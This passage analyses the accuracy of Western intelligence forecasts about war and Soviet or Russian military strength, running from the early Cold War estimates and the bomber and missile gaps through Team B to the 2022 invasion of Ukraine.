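The agencies were now calling war unlikely in the year that NIE-3 had marked as the peak of relative Soviet strength. They still thought Soviet forces could seize large parts of Europe and Asia. Their forecast had changed mainly because they gave more weight to what Soviet leaders stood to lose, as the CIA had done in April 1950.

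NIE-48 proved right, since no general war came in 1952. But even if the chance of general war had been 20 percent in each year from 1951 to 1954, the chance of avoiding it in all four years would have been about 41 percent.

### A worst case that kept its distance

Alongside the papers on intentions, the agencies produced a second series on what Soviet forces could do to the United States and its allies. Garthoff describes these as worst-case estimates, which cover the most a rival could plausibly do rather than what it will most likely do. He found that they usually placed the possible attack one and a half to two years ahead, and that this interval stayed the same as the years passed. This is an early documented case of a receding date, a warning date that moves later as time passes. Britain's ten-year rule had rolled forward in a similar way, but it placed war ten years away and so discouraged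 preparation, while the American estimates always placed the possible attack close enough to be urgent.

These papers did not address whether war was likely, so the changes to their date were not a series of failed predictions. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* includes a similar evaluation, of a Soviet attack on the United States, which explicitly makes no judgment on whether Moscow would start a war. Planners need a date to plan against, as the British chiefs did when they chose 1939.

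Even so, anyone who read several of these papers in a row could have noticed that the readiness date kept moving. If analysts in 1950 were right that the Soviets would be able to carry out a certain attack in 1952, analysts in 1952 should have reported that the Soviets could already do it. Either the earlier estimates had set the date too early, Western defences had improved, or the date was only a planning convention. Garthoff says the dates were "postulated", which suggests the last of these. Not every paper forecast the same number of years ahead. The CIA's *NIE 65*, from 1953, projected Soviet bloc forces as far as 1957.

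Analysts preferred the worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean arming more than necessary. Garthoff thinks this reasoning was incomplete because the agencies treated Soviet plans as fixed and almost never considered that Moscow might be reacting to what the United States did. If arming against the worst case makes a rival more fearful, it can make war more likely.

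### London's later date and Ottawa's missing one

British analysts reasoned from the state of the Soviet economy and arrived at a later year. On 27 January 1950 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee discussed 1956/57 as the "probable earliest date for a war". Major General Strong, speaking for the Joint Intelligence Bureau, said the Soviets would probably want to put their economy in order first, and would not think themselves fully prepared until their next five-year plan ended at the beginning of 1956. But he cautioned that they could go to war almost at once if they expected no opposition, and the bureau wanted to counter the idea that their economy would quickly fail in an earlier war. Another member, Dr Blount, suggested that a surprise atomic attack on Britain might shock Western Europe so much that Soviet troops could simply occupy it.

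The Americans and British then tried to write a joint estimate, "Soviet Intentions and Capabilities, 1950–1954", of more than 100 pages. Sayle's *The Next War* dates it to October 1951, though the British draft's reference number suggests 1950. The drafters agreed that the danger would last until about 1954, when NATO forces would be strong enough to withstand a surprise attack. They disagreed about when Moscow would think a war feasible. The British said not before 1955, when the Soviet economy and air defences might be able to bear a long war. The Americans thought the Soviet lead in the air would shrink after 1952 and the lead in war production and stocks would end in 1953, so Moscow might prefer to fight soon.

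The British and the Americans could both have been right about Soviet forces. The British asked when the Soviet Union would be strongest in absolute terms, and the Americans asked when it would be strongest compared with the West. A state that is growing stronger, but more slowly than its rivals, reaches its relative peak before its absolute one. Which measure mattered depended on whether Soviet leaders thought war was coming anyway, and neither side had good evidence on that.

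In July 1950 Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee began a series of papers called "The Imminence of War". The first found that the fighting in Korea had not significantly changed the likelihood of the Soviets starting a major war. But General Charles Foulkes, then head of the army, expected the United States to send nearly all its home-based ground troops to Korea, which would leave the West at its most vulnerable for several months from about September. In August the Canadian chiefs of staff concluded that war was more likely in the next twelve months than ever before, and probably more likely than it would be afterwards.

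When those twelve months were almost over, the committee reported that it had no evidence that war was likely in 1951. The chiefs sent the paper back, and one complained of an "air of optimism". Foulkes conceded that there was no sign the Soviets meant to start a war that year, but said there was no sign they didn't, which was close to the State Department's argument of April 1950. The redraft left out the sentence saying that no available information pointed to such an intention. The chiefs had predicted that the dangerous year would probably be followed by safer ones, but in 1952, after it had ended, they still held that the risk had not diminished for the purposes of military requirements.

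Sayle thinks the chiefs probably feared that a reassuring paper would slow rearmament. In April 1951 finance officials had asked for a sombre assessment so that their minister's budget speech would not sound too hopeful. Canada's diplomats worried that ministers would stop listening if repeated warnings came to nothing. They had the series renamed "The Current Risks of War" in September 1951 because using the word "imminence" seemed to prejudge the answer. Arnold Heeney, their senior official, later told the chiefs that nations appeared to assess the risk of war "to suit their particular circumstances".

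The dates given in 1950 and 1951 therefore depended heavily on what each group had chosen to measure.

| Who gave the date | Period of danger | What it was based on |
|---|---|---|
| British committee, January 1950 | From 1956/57 | End of the next Soviet five-year plan |
| NSC-68, April 1950 | From 1954 | 200 Soviet atomic bombs |
| Canadian chiefs, August 1950 | The next twelve months | American troops tied down in Korea |
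| NIE-3, November 1950 | Now through 1954, peak about 1952 | Soviet strength relative to the West |
| British side of the joint paper | From 1955 | Soviet economy and air defence |

The forecasters who asked whether Moscow wanted a war were more accurate. In November 1951 the British committee sent Ottawa a paper concluding that the Soviet government would wish to avoid total war up to the end of 1954. This three-year event forecast covered most of the period the Americans feared, and it was right. The Canadian committee judged a deliberate Soviet war unlikely in 1952 and again in 1953, both times correctly. Maurice Pope, Canada's ambassador in Brussels, wrote in 1951 that he had never heard of "a single shred of good evidence" that the Soviets meant to make offensive war.

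### Stalin's intentions and the effect of rearmament

Soviet documents released since the 1990s show that Stalin approved the North Korean attack in early 1950 after refusing earlier requests, so Western analysts were right to see Moscow behind it. But he kept Soviet ground troops out of the fighting. In October 1950, while urging Mao Zedong to send Chinese forces, he wrote that if war with the United States was inevitable, it had better come now than in a few years, when Japan would have recovered its strength. Moltke had made a similar argument in 1914, and Stalin's message makes the worry in NIE-15 look more reasonable. Still, Stalin was using the argument to get China to fight. No document that historians generally accept shows that the Soviet Union decided to start a general war in these years or set a date for one.

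Defenders of the 1950 warnings can reply that the danger was real and that Western rearmament removed it. This is a fair defence of NSC-68. Nitze's group described what might happen in 1954 "on a continuation of our present programs", and hoped that a build-up would postpone the date. The United States did not continue those programmes, so peace in 1954 cannot refute the forecast. Some of the least alarmist observers also credited rearmament. In 1952 Canadian diplomats argued that rearmament and the growing American atomic arsenal together provided a strong deterrent, and that Stalin, unlike Hitler, was unlikely to risk a full-scale war whose outcome was in doubt.

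The reply that Western rearmament averted war is much weaker for NIE-3 and the American side of the joint paper, because those estimates apparently already allowed for rearmament and treated it as the reason the Soviet lead would shrink. On this reasoning, the danger was greatest while the West was still rearming, since Moscow might strike before it lost its advantage. The CIA wrote in 1951 that this risk would "become more acute as Western defense programs progress". Another American appraisal from that year, published by the Office of the Historian, warned that Western rearmament might convince the Soviets to fight "without delay". Rearmament should therefore have made 1951 to 1953 more dangerous, yet those years passed without a general war.

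Much of the deterrent may also have predated the build-up. The CIA expected that even in mid-1953 NATO's European forces could probably only delay a full-scale attack. According to NIE-48, the destruction that a war would bring to the Soviet Union was Moscow's main reason for restraint. Nitze's group had thought in April 1950, before the build-up, that American atomic forces were "probably adequate" to deter a deliberate attack for the moment. Enlarging those forces may have kept the threat convincing as Soviet atomic stocks grew, but nobody can say what Stalin would have done otherwise.

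By 1954 the Soviet ability to strike had grown. A draft of the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* from that year described the Soviet challenge, including the approach to "nuclear plenty", as a greater peril than any the United States had faced before. Yet an earlier American policy paper, written after Stalin's death and excerpted by Alpha History, had judged a deliberate Soviet war against the United States unlikely through mid-1955. Officials now believed that the Soviets had the bombs but would probably not attack, much as the CIA had argued before it changed its estimate in June 1950.

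## Forecasts of Soviet bomber and missile numbers, 1955 to the 1980s

Once American analysts accepted that the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, they had to estimate how many aircraft and missiles it would have for delivering them. Their forecasts usually gave a number and a year. The forecasts did not cover whether Moscow would attack, but any estimate of when the Soviet Union would be ready for nuclear war depended on them. They are fairly easy to score because analysts later counted most of the weapons using American satellite images.

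### The bomber gap and the missile gap

From 1955, US intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have a fleet of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, the kind that could reach the United States. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the bomber gap. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and several weeks later a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. By 1959 many Americans wrongly believed there was also a missile gap, a dangerous and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), this belief influenced the very close presidential election of 1960.

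The figures below come from Garthoff, who compared the National Intelligence Estimates with later counts.

| Estimate made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than about 150, plus 50 fitted as tankers |
| 1954 | 850 refuelling tankers by 1959 | About 70 |
| 1954 to early 1957 | About 700 medium bombers by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| December 1957 | 100 ICBMs by mid-1959, up to 500 by mid-1961 | Four in 1961 |
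| February 1960 | 250 launchers for medium and intermediate-range missiles by mid-1961, then no growth | 709 by 1964 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 ICBMs by mid-1963 | 209, the level from 1963 to 1965 |
| June 1961, Air Force only | Up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966 | Reached in 1971 |

Several of these figures are upper limits, so the actual total of four missiles is within a forecast of "up to 500". But a limit 125 times higher than the outcome is of no use to a planner. The same analysts also expected 100 ICBMs by mid-1959, when the Soviets had at most a few.

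Analysts were much better at forecasting when the first Soviet ICBM would enter service, at least early on. Garthoff found that every estimate from October 1954 to March 1957 gave 1960 or 1961, and he dates the first deployment to 1961. But Smith's list of Soviet weapons gives a later main date for the October 1954 estimate. After the Soviet launches of 1957 proved that the missile could fly, analysts brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959, which was less accurate.

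### Why the numbers were too high

The forecasts were wrong partly because analysts lacked evidence. Photographs of aircraft factories from U-2 spy planes helped the CIA discredit the bomber gap by 1958, but missile deployment was harder to track. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, analysts in the CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had problems. Air Force analysts thought the Soviets had finished testing and were already deploying it. Satellite photographs settled the argument in 1961 by showing that the Soviets had deployed only a few of their bulky first ICBMs. Soviet leaders were waiting for a better model.

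Analysts had no count of Soviet missiles, so they estimated how many Soviet factories could make. According to Smith, the overestimate probably came mainly from leading American missile experts, who judged how many ICBMs the Soviets could manufacture in a given time after a successful test. The experts may have been right about the factories, but Soviet leaders chose not to build the missiles, and no one could have predicted that choice by calculating capacity.

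Smith denied that the agencies had fallen for false information from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A 1989 CIA review, which Garthoff reprints, contradicts him. It found that the agencies took seriously Khrushchev's boast that ICBMs would be "turned out like sausages", because they had no photographs to check it against. Smith was defending his own office, so the later review is probably more reliable.

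British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, so a lack of evidence only partly explains the American errors. American analysts also hedged towards the worst case, as they had in the early 1950s. But this too is only a partial explanation, because a general habit of hedging should have raised every forecast, and the Americans badly underestimated the bombers and missiles that the Soviets aimed at Europe and Asia.

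Garthoff attributes this pattern to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival shares one's own priorities. American planners feared a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", as The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) puts it, while Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and concentrated first on threats close to home. Analysts made the same mistake when they forecast 850 tankers for a Soviet air force that had no experience of refuelling in flight, because they assumed it must want its bombers to reach America.

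The armed services also had an interest in what the forecasts showed. Air Force intelligence gave the highest ICBM forecasts, and a large Soviet force strengthened the case for more American bombers and missiles. Army and Navy analysts gave the lowest and most accurate forecasts, but low figures may also have helped their services, which competed with the Air Force for money. The CIA's forecasts were in between, closer to the Air Force's.

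A dispute over troop numbers shows how poorly supported some of the services' figures were. In January 1960 Khrushchev said the Soviet armed forces had 3.6 million men; the American estimate was then 4.3 million. The CIA's director ordered a new study, and the services submitted figures that added up to an even higher total. They often could not justify these figures when CIA analysts asked for details. By May all the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct", although he had exaggerated Soviet missile strength.

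In December 1960 Air Force intelligence warned of "a very critical twenty-four month period" in which Moscow might think it had the advantage and force the United States to choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came 22 months later, so the warning would count as a success if scored only on its date. But Garthoff traces the crisis to Soviet weakness in strategic weapons, and Moscow backed down.

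### The missed build-up of the 1960s and Wohlstetter's comparison

The agencies cut their ICBM forecasts sharply in September 1961. Within two years their longer-range forecasts were too low, and they remained so for most of the decade.

| Estimate made | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
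| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even Air Force intelligence, which dissented in 1964, expected only 600 to 900 launchers in 1970. Analysts assumed that Moscow wanted just enough missiles to deter an attack, and in 1964 they stated without dissent that it would not try to match the American total of missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. In a 1976 review of their own record, CIA analysts admitted that the estimates of these years had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were to build a large force, however long it took. According to the Wilson Center, people in the intelligence agencies and the Johnson administration saw the estimates of Soviet nuclear forces as a problem by the mid-1960s.

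The same estimates were accurate in the short term. The 1963 paper was right about 1963 to 1965 but wrong about 1969. Satellites could photograph launchers while the Soviets were still building them, so analysts could count some of the launchers that would be ready in the next year or two. For later years, they had to guess what Soviet leaders would decide.

In 1974 the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared official forecasts of Soviet forces with later counts. He argued that the United States had repeatedly forecast too few weapons, contrary to the popular idea that exaggerated American forecasts were driving an arms race. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) cites Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but Gray thought the belief in a race was not unreasonable because each side watched the other's weapons programmes closely.

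Garthoff's figures support Wohlstetter on the ICBM forecasts of the mid-1960s. In all five rows above, even the top of the forecast range was too low. But the result depends on the years chosen. Starting in 1957 adds the missile gap, the largest error, when the forecasts were too high. Smith wrote in 1969 that one could easily list forecasts that were too low, others that were too high and others that were about right. Aspin (1980), who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing intelligence, also called the record mixed in the title of his paper, *Debate Over U.S. Strategy A Mixed Record*.

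Whether forecasts were too high or too low also depended on the weapon. In the late 1960s, analysts underestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs but forecast up to 7,000 launchers for defence against ballistic missiles. The Soviets built one such system, around Moscow, and a treaty later limited it to 100 launchers.

The five rows are not independent forecasts either. They are closer to one mistake than to five, because each year analysts reused the previous paper's assumption that Moscow wanted only a modest deterrent.

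Low forecasts also cannot show that there was no race. Garthoff notes that the United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the following five years. The Soviet increase looks like an attempt to catch up, whether or not American analysts predicted it. Wohlstetter's comparison is better evidence against the claim that intelligence always exaggerates than against the idea of a race.

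### Forecasts of new weapons after 1970

After missing the build-up, analysts based later forecasts on its pace, but the Soviets never deployed missiles that fast again. The 1989 CIA review, reprinted by Garthoff, covered 17 weapon systems whose entry into service the agencies had forecast since 1970. Ten entered service later than forecast, six on time and one earlier. In 1975 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would replace more than 90 percent of their long-range missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60 percent. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated the pace of replacement, even in its lowest projection.

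In 1972 analysts expected a new Soviet heavy bomber in 1978. They repeatedly postponed the expected date, and the bomber entered service in small numbers in 1988.

In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that each weapon forecast looked reasonable by itself, but that building all the weapons would have required a massive increase in Soviet spending. Suppose, for illustration, that ten programmes each have a 70 percent chance of arriving on time. A planner could reasonably expect any one of them to do so, but should expect only about seven of the ten, and the chance that all ten arrive on time is under 3 percent if their delays are independent. The analysts could not tell which programmes would slip, but by 1986 they could lower the total without having to identify them, by simulating thousands of outcomes. They proposed explaining the problem in a footnote to that year's estimate, but the proposal failed.

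The agencies forecast launcher numbers more accurately, because the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreed limit in 1972. Their ranges for total Soviet warheads also contained the true figure from 1970 to 1977. In the mid-1970s this was partly luck, because two errors cancelled out. Analysts expected new missiles too soon, but they assumed submarine missiles would carry only about half as many warheads as they did.

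### Team B in 1976

Some members of the president's intelligence advisory board thought the mid-1970s estimates still understated the Soviet threat. They asked for a panel of outside critics who would see the same secret evidence and write a rival estimate. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Richard Pipes led the panel, known as Team B, and its conclusions soon leaked to the press.

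Team B's main claim concerned Soviet aims. Its members wrote that within ten years the Soviets "may well expect to achieve a degree of military superiority" that would let them challenge vital Western interests directly. This is a forecast of what Soviet leaders would expect, rather than of war or superiority itself, and it is qualified by "may well", so it would be hard to prove wrong. Even so, by 1986 the Soviet Union was weakening, and its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was pressing for disarmament.

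The panel expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire medium bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It warned that they might turn the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile, into an ICBM, and expected a mobile system for shooting down missiles. Neither happened. The panel saw no sign that the civilian economy was limiting spending on strategic weapons, and thought it was unlikely to do so soon. CIA analysts later found that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases.

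Team B also found it ominous that US intelligence had no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines. The State Department had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet war plans in April 1950. An agency can fairly say that it might have missed something, but if it treats a lack of evidence as a sign of danger, no finding could be reassuring.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He was not neutral, since he had argued against this reading of Soviet intentions since 1978, but the bomber count and the missing weapons do not depend on his opinion.

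Team B's best defence is in its own introduction, republished in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). The panel said it had studied what the Russians were striving for, "without trying to assess their chances of success". If so, the Soviet failure to gain superiority does not refute its claim about Soviet aims. This defence is reasonable, but it does not cover the Backfire forecast or the missile accuracy estimates, which were claims about capability.

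### The window of vulnerability

Those accuracies mattered because the American Minuteman force consisted of 1,000 ICBMs in underground silos. By the mid-1970s the Soviets were fitting their missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. A common American calculation was that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of US ICBMs with only 210 of their own. With ten warheads each, those 210 missiles would carry 2,100, or about two for every American silo.

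People who feared such a strike argued that it would leave the president with bombers and submarine missiles, which were then suited to attacking cities but not Soviet silos. If the president used them, the Soviets would destroy American cities with their remaining missiles. He might do nothing, and the Soviets, knowing this, could take greater risks around the world. They expected the danger to begin in the early 1980s and last until the United States had new missiles in the mid to late 1980s. This period became known as the window of vulnerability.

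Official estimates of when Soviet missiles would seriously threaten Minuteman kept changing. The 1973 estimate gave 1982, and the next gave 1981 to 1985. In 1978, after Soviet missile tests had gone better than expected, analysts brought the date forward to 1980–81. By the mid-1980s they had put it back to the early 1990s.

The later date was about right. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared the American estimates with papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry. The usual measure of missile accuracy is the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads fall, so a smaller radius means greater accuracy.

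| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First type with separately aimed warheads, from 1974 | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Next generation, from 1988 | | About 220 m for the silo-based missiles |

A small difference in missile accuracy greatly changes how many silos an attack destroys. In the standard formula, the chance that a silo survives one warhead is 0.5 raised to the power (r/c)², where r is the distance within which the warhead destroys the silo and c is the accuracy. In 1981 US intelligence thought that two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force. If that figure assumed an accuracy of about 250 metres, changing the accuracy alone to 375 metres reduces the damage to about 48 percent. Podvig's fuller calculation, which uses the missiles the Soviets actually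 had each year, shows that even in 1991 they barely had the capability that US intelligence had reported for 1981.

The first row also weakens a point in Team B's favour. Garthoff, who wrote before these papers were available, thought American analysts had underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s. According to the Soviet figures, the estimate that Team B attacked as complacent already overstated that accuracy. Podvig thinks Team B influenced later estimates, while Garthoff attributes the changes in the accuracy estimates to the new missile tests.

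American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet missile silos. They thought the silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest could withstand 1,500, and in 1979 about 40 percent of all the silos could withstand 150 or less. In 1978 US intelligence calculated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the number at about 300.

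Podvig's evidence is limited because much of it comes from one official's papers and because the Soviets measured accuracy in test flights of about 6,300 kilometres. A missile fired at an American silo would have had to fly 8,000 or 9,000 kilometres. The longer flight would probably have made the missiles less accurate, which strengthens his conclusion.

The United States had to act on what it knew in 1980, which is a fair defense of the warnings as far as the missile tests go. It is harder to justify the conclusion that a threat to Minuteman created a danger of war or blackmail. The estimate for 1973 had already noted that American nuclear forces as a whole would still deter an attack. A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft made the same argument in 1983, although it was still using the older and more alarming estimates of Soviet accuracy. The claim that American rearmament closed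 the window is wrong because the Soviets did not have the capability in the first place.

Podvig also considered whether Team B could have been right about Soviet aims while the agencies were wrong about Soviet missiles. He found that Moscow had put most of its effort into forces that could survive an attack and strike back, such as mobile missiles and early-warning radars, and had dropped a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate. The dropped warhead is the stronger evidence against Team B's view, because a state planning to fight a nuclear war would also want survivable forces. Podvig accepts that the Soviets may have sought some advantage, and Garthoff thinks the documents cannot fully settle what Soviet leaders believed. But in 1981, when the window of vulnerability was supposed to be opening, Soviet intelligence began an unparalleled alert for a surprise nuclear attack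 by the United States and NATO. Its alarm, which peaked in late 1983, is hard to reconcile with a leadership that thought it had the upper hand.

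## The 2021 and 2022 warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine

US officials warned publicly of a large Russian invasion of Ukraine twelve weeks before it began on 24 February 2022. Satellites had shown analysts Russian troops gathering near Ukraine in the autumn of 2021. In the 1960s American satellites had similarly photographed Soviet missile launchers under construction, which made forecasts a year or two ahead fairly good. In 2021 analysts also had intelligence on what Moscow planned to do with its forces.

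### From the first warnings to the invasion

In early November 2021, CIA director William Burns travelled to Moscow to warn that Washington knew what Russia was planning. In the BBC's *Ukraine*, a person directly involved said Putin felt he had "a closing window of opportunity" to bring Ukraine back under Russian influence. Moltke had made much the same argument for war in 1914.

The first detailed public forecast came on 3 December 2021, when an official said Russia was planning a possible offensive that could begin "as soon as early 2022" with an estimated 175,000 personnel, half of them already near Ukraine (Associated Press, *U.S. intelligence finds Russia planning Ukraine offensive*, 2021). Reports disagreed about how many troops were already there. DW cited a US intelligence document that put the number at 94,000, while CBS News' *U.S. warns of possible Russian invasion of Ukraine with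 175,000 troops* gave about 70,000 and added that they lacked the support units needed for an invasion. *US intelligence sees Russian plan for possible Ukraine invasion* (2021) reported that officials stressed the intelligence did not show that Putin had decided to carry out the plan.

Ramos (2022), in *La guerre d’Ukraine et le renseignement*, lists the main disclosures that followed in January. In mid-January the White House said Russia had sent operatives into Ukraine to fabricate a pretext for war. On 22 January the British government accused the Kremlin of preparing to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and named him. On 3 February the Pentagon said Moscow planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, according to DW's *US alleges Russian plot to fabricate Ukraine attack* (2022).

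| Date | Russian forces near Ukraine | What US officials said about Putin's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December | About 70,000 to 94,000, with 175,000 planned | Intelligence did not show that he had decided |
| Early February | 110,000, with 150,000 expected by mid-February | They did not know |
| 11 February | More than 100,000, enough for "a major military action" | They knew of no final decision |
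| 18 February | 169,000 to 190,000 | Biden was "convinced" that he had decided |

The figures for early February come from SBS's *Ukraine plays down Russian invasion fears as US sounds alarm*. The American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe gave the last count, which included Russia's National Guard and the separatist forces in eastern Ukraine, so it only roughly matches the 175,000 forecast in December.

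In December the officials described a plan and a period in which Russia might carry it out, and by 11 February they were also saying that Russia was ready. Biden had already gone further in January, when, as Ramos recounts, he told a press conference that Putin had no choice but to intervene after committing so much to the build-up. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had made up his mind and that Kyiv would be a target.

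### The date of 16 February

On 11 February 2022 Politico reported that Biden had told allied leaders Russia might attack on 16 February. Other news organisations repeated the date, and President Zelensky declared the 16th a day of national unity.

In public, US officials were much more careful. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that same afternoon that Russia could attack "any day now", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022). He said an attack might come before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, but "we can't pinpoint the day at this point". He found it hard to give percentages and spoke only of "a very distinct possibility". When a reporter told him that Western officials had said on PBS that Putin had already decided, he denied that this was the US government's view. Associated Press' *White House says Russia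 could invade Ukraine within the week* (2022) likewise reported that an invasion could come within the week. A few days later, the White House still said that an invasion could begin that week and that Russia's choice remained unclear.

As a forecast of the day of the invasion, 16 February was eight days early. Sullivan's warning that an invasion could come "any day now" covered the right period, though he emphasised the days before 20 February, and no single day without an invasion could have proved it wrong. Anyone who judged the warnings by the 16th would have started to dismiss them just before Russia invaded.

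The date may also have been right when the Americans obtained it. Ramos thinks the disclosures probably disrupted and delayed the offensive, which gave Ukraine more time to prepare. He doesn't offer direct evidence of a delay, and only Russian records could show whether there was one. Similarly, a correct warning about a staged pretext would look false if exposure persuaded Moscow to drop the plot.

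### Troops, logistics and a source inside the plan

Ramos, working from public reports, credits American success to both technical collection and human sources, including well-placed people in the Kremlin whom Washington had recruited over many years. Satellite images showed where the troops were, but only the other sources could show what Russia planned to do with them.

Logistics helped to distinguish a bluff from preparations for an invasion. In December 2021 the troops near Ukraine lacked support units. By February 2022, the forecaster Robert de Neufville recalled in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), Russia was moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts. A bluffing army has less need for blood, although de Neufville conceded that a country trying to make its bluff convincing would send it too.

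The warnings also included forecasts that outsiders could check before any war began. Sullivan pointed out that officials had predicted the build-up and that it had gone as they said in November, December and January. People who distrusted the agencies could compare their forecasts with commercial satellite photographs and social media videos of Russian trains. Forecasts of war five or ten years ahead rarely include such intermediate predictions.

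Asked about Iraq, Sullivan pointed to the visible build-up. He said the 2003 intelligence had concerned "a hidden thing", whereas now anyone could see more than 100,000 troops on the border. He was right about the troops, but Putin's intention was still hidden. The public and most allies had to trust American sources about it without being able to examine them, and several allies did not trust them.

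### Why Paris and Berlin doubted it

Within two weeks of the invasion, General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde*, "The Americans said that the Russians were going to attack, and they were right." He said the French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other ways to bring down Zelensky. Euronews' *French military intelligence chief leaves job over Ukraine war failures* (2022) quotes both remarks. At the end of March, General Eric Vidaud lost his post as head of military intelligence after about seven months. One report attributed his departure to "insufficient briefings", and another to a reorganisation.

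His service defended itself by saying that its job was to provide intelligence on operations, "not on premeditation". A military source told AFP that the service had concluded Russia had the means to invade, and that events had proved it right. This excuse relies on the difference between being ready to invade and invading, and it's fair if nobody had asked the service about Putin's intentions. But the view Burkhard described was about whether Russia would attack, and it was wrong.

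The German case is harder to judge. Bruno Kahl, head of the foreign intelligence service (BND), later said the BND had been confident of a large-scale invasion two weeks beforehand. Yet Michaels (2024) reports in *Caught off guard?* that on 16 February the BND told the Bundestag's defence committee that Russia was ready to attack at any time but that the order had not yet been given. Sullivan had said much the same about an order five days earlier, so the statement was not in itself a mistake. Michaels criticises the BND for recognising Russia's readiness later than other Western services and for seeming less sure of Putin's intention. Kahl arrived in Kyiv for talks on the evening of 23 February and had to make a 40-hour drive out, which suggests that he did not expect the attack the next morning.

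Kahl told a parliamentary hearing in October 2022 that the BND had warned for years that Putin would keep using force, and that people had dismissed this as fearmongering. Even if it had, ministers could not have known from such a general warning to prepare for an invasion in February. Robert Habeck, the vice chancellor, later accused the BND of warning late and of misjudging Moscow's intentions early on. No other minister repeated this in public. Some of the blame may belong with the ministers and their staff. Officials told Michaels that they had been sceptical of the American and British disclosures because they did not know the sources, and outside experts found little interest within the government in discussing a full invasion.

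Ramos writes that France and Germany had similar information to the Americans and interpreted it differently. They probably did have similar information about Russian troops, but perhaps not about Russian plans, since those German officials did not know where the intelligence on the plans came from. The disagreement therefore cannot be attributed to differences in analysis alone.

Many independent experts reasoned as the French did. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) reviewed English-language forecasts made between late 2021 and the invasion and found that most rejected the idea of an all-out attack. They usually argued that Russia would face a long war, heavy sanctions and trouble at home, that its leaders could see this, and that they would therefore hold back. The first two claims were largely correct. Driedger and Polianskii, who had also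 thought an invasion unlikely, believe the third was wrong because Putin had become more willing to take risks since the mid-2000s and was too sure that the risks were small. Russia had not even moved its financial reserves out of reach of Western governments before it attacked.

They are honest that evidence of either trait was scarce beforehand, but that scarcity makes their explanation less useful, since the next analyst may not see the signs either. De Neufville answered "probably not" in January because an invasion made no sense to him, and later called his error mirror-imaging. Clay Graubard, the other guest in that interview, thought an invasion was not irrational given what Putin believed about Ukraine and the West.

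Michaels found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings from researchers at German think tanks and universities. She studied selected experts in Germany, while Driedger and Polianskii studied the most prominent opinions in English, so their findings can both be right even though they seem to conflict. Her evidence shows that ministers in Berlin could have heard good warnings, but not that most experts were giving them.

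### Kyiv within days

American officials correctly predicted the invasion but badly misjudged how the war would go. Fox News reported in early February 2022 that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had privately told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. When the fighting began, Washington offered to evacuate Zelensky. Kyiv did not fall, and Russian troops withdrew from the region about five weeks later.

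According to Ramos, the United States overestimated the Russian army and underestimated Ukrainian determination. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, and called this "a bad assessment on my part". Senators then pressed for a review of how the agencies judge an ally's will to fight. Burkhard (2022) wrote in *Ordre du jour n° 13*, an order of the day issued on 22 April, that very few of the French had expected such resistance either.

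A later explanation, in The Cipher Brief's *What analysts missed before Russia’s invasion and what they’re still missing*, is that almost all the experts who were wrong had trained as specialists on the Russian army, and almost none knew Ukraine well. This would explain why they misjudged Ukraine, but it's an odd reason to be wrong about Russia's own forces. Ramos points instead to factors that tank counts leave out, such as soldiers' willingness to fight and corruption in the defence industry.

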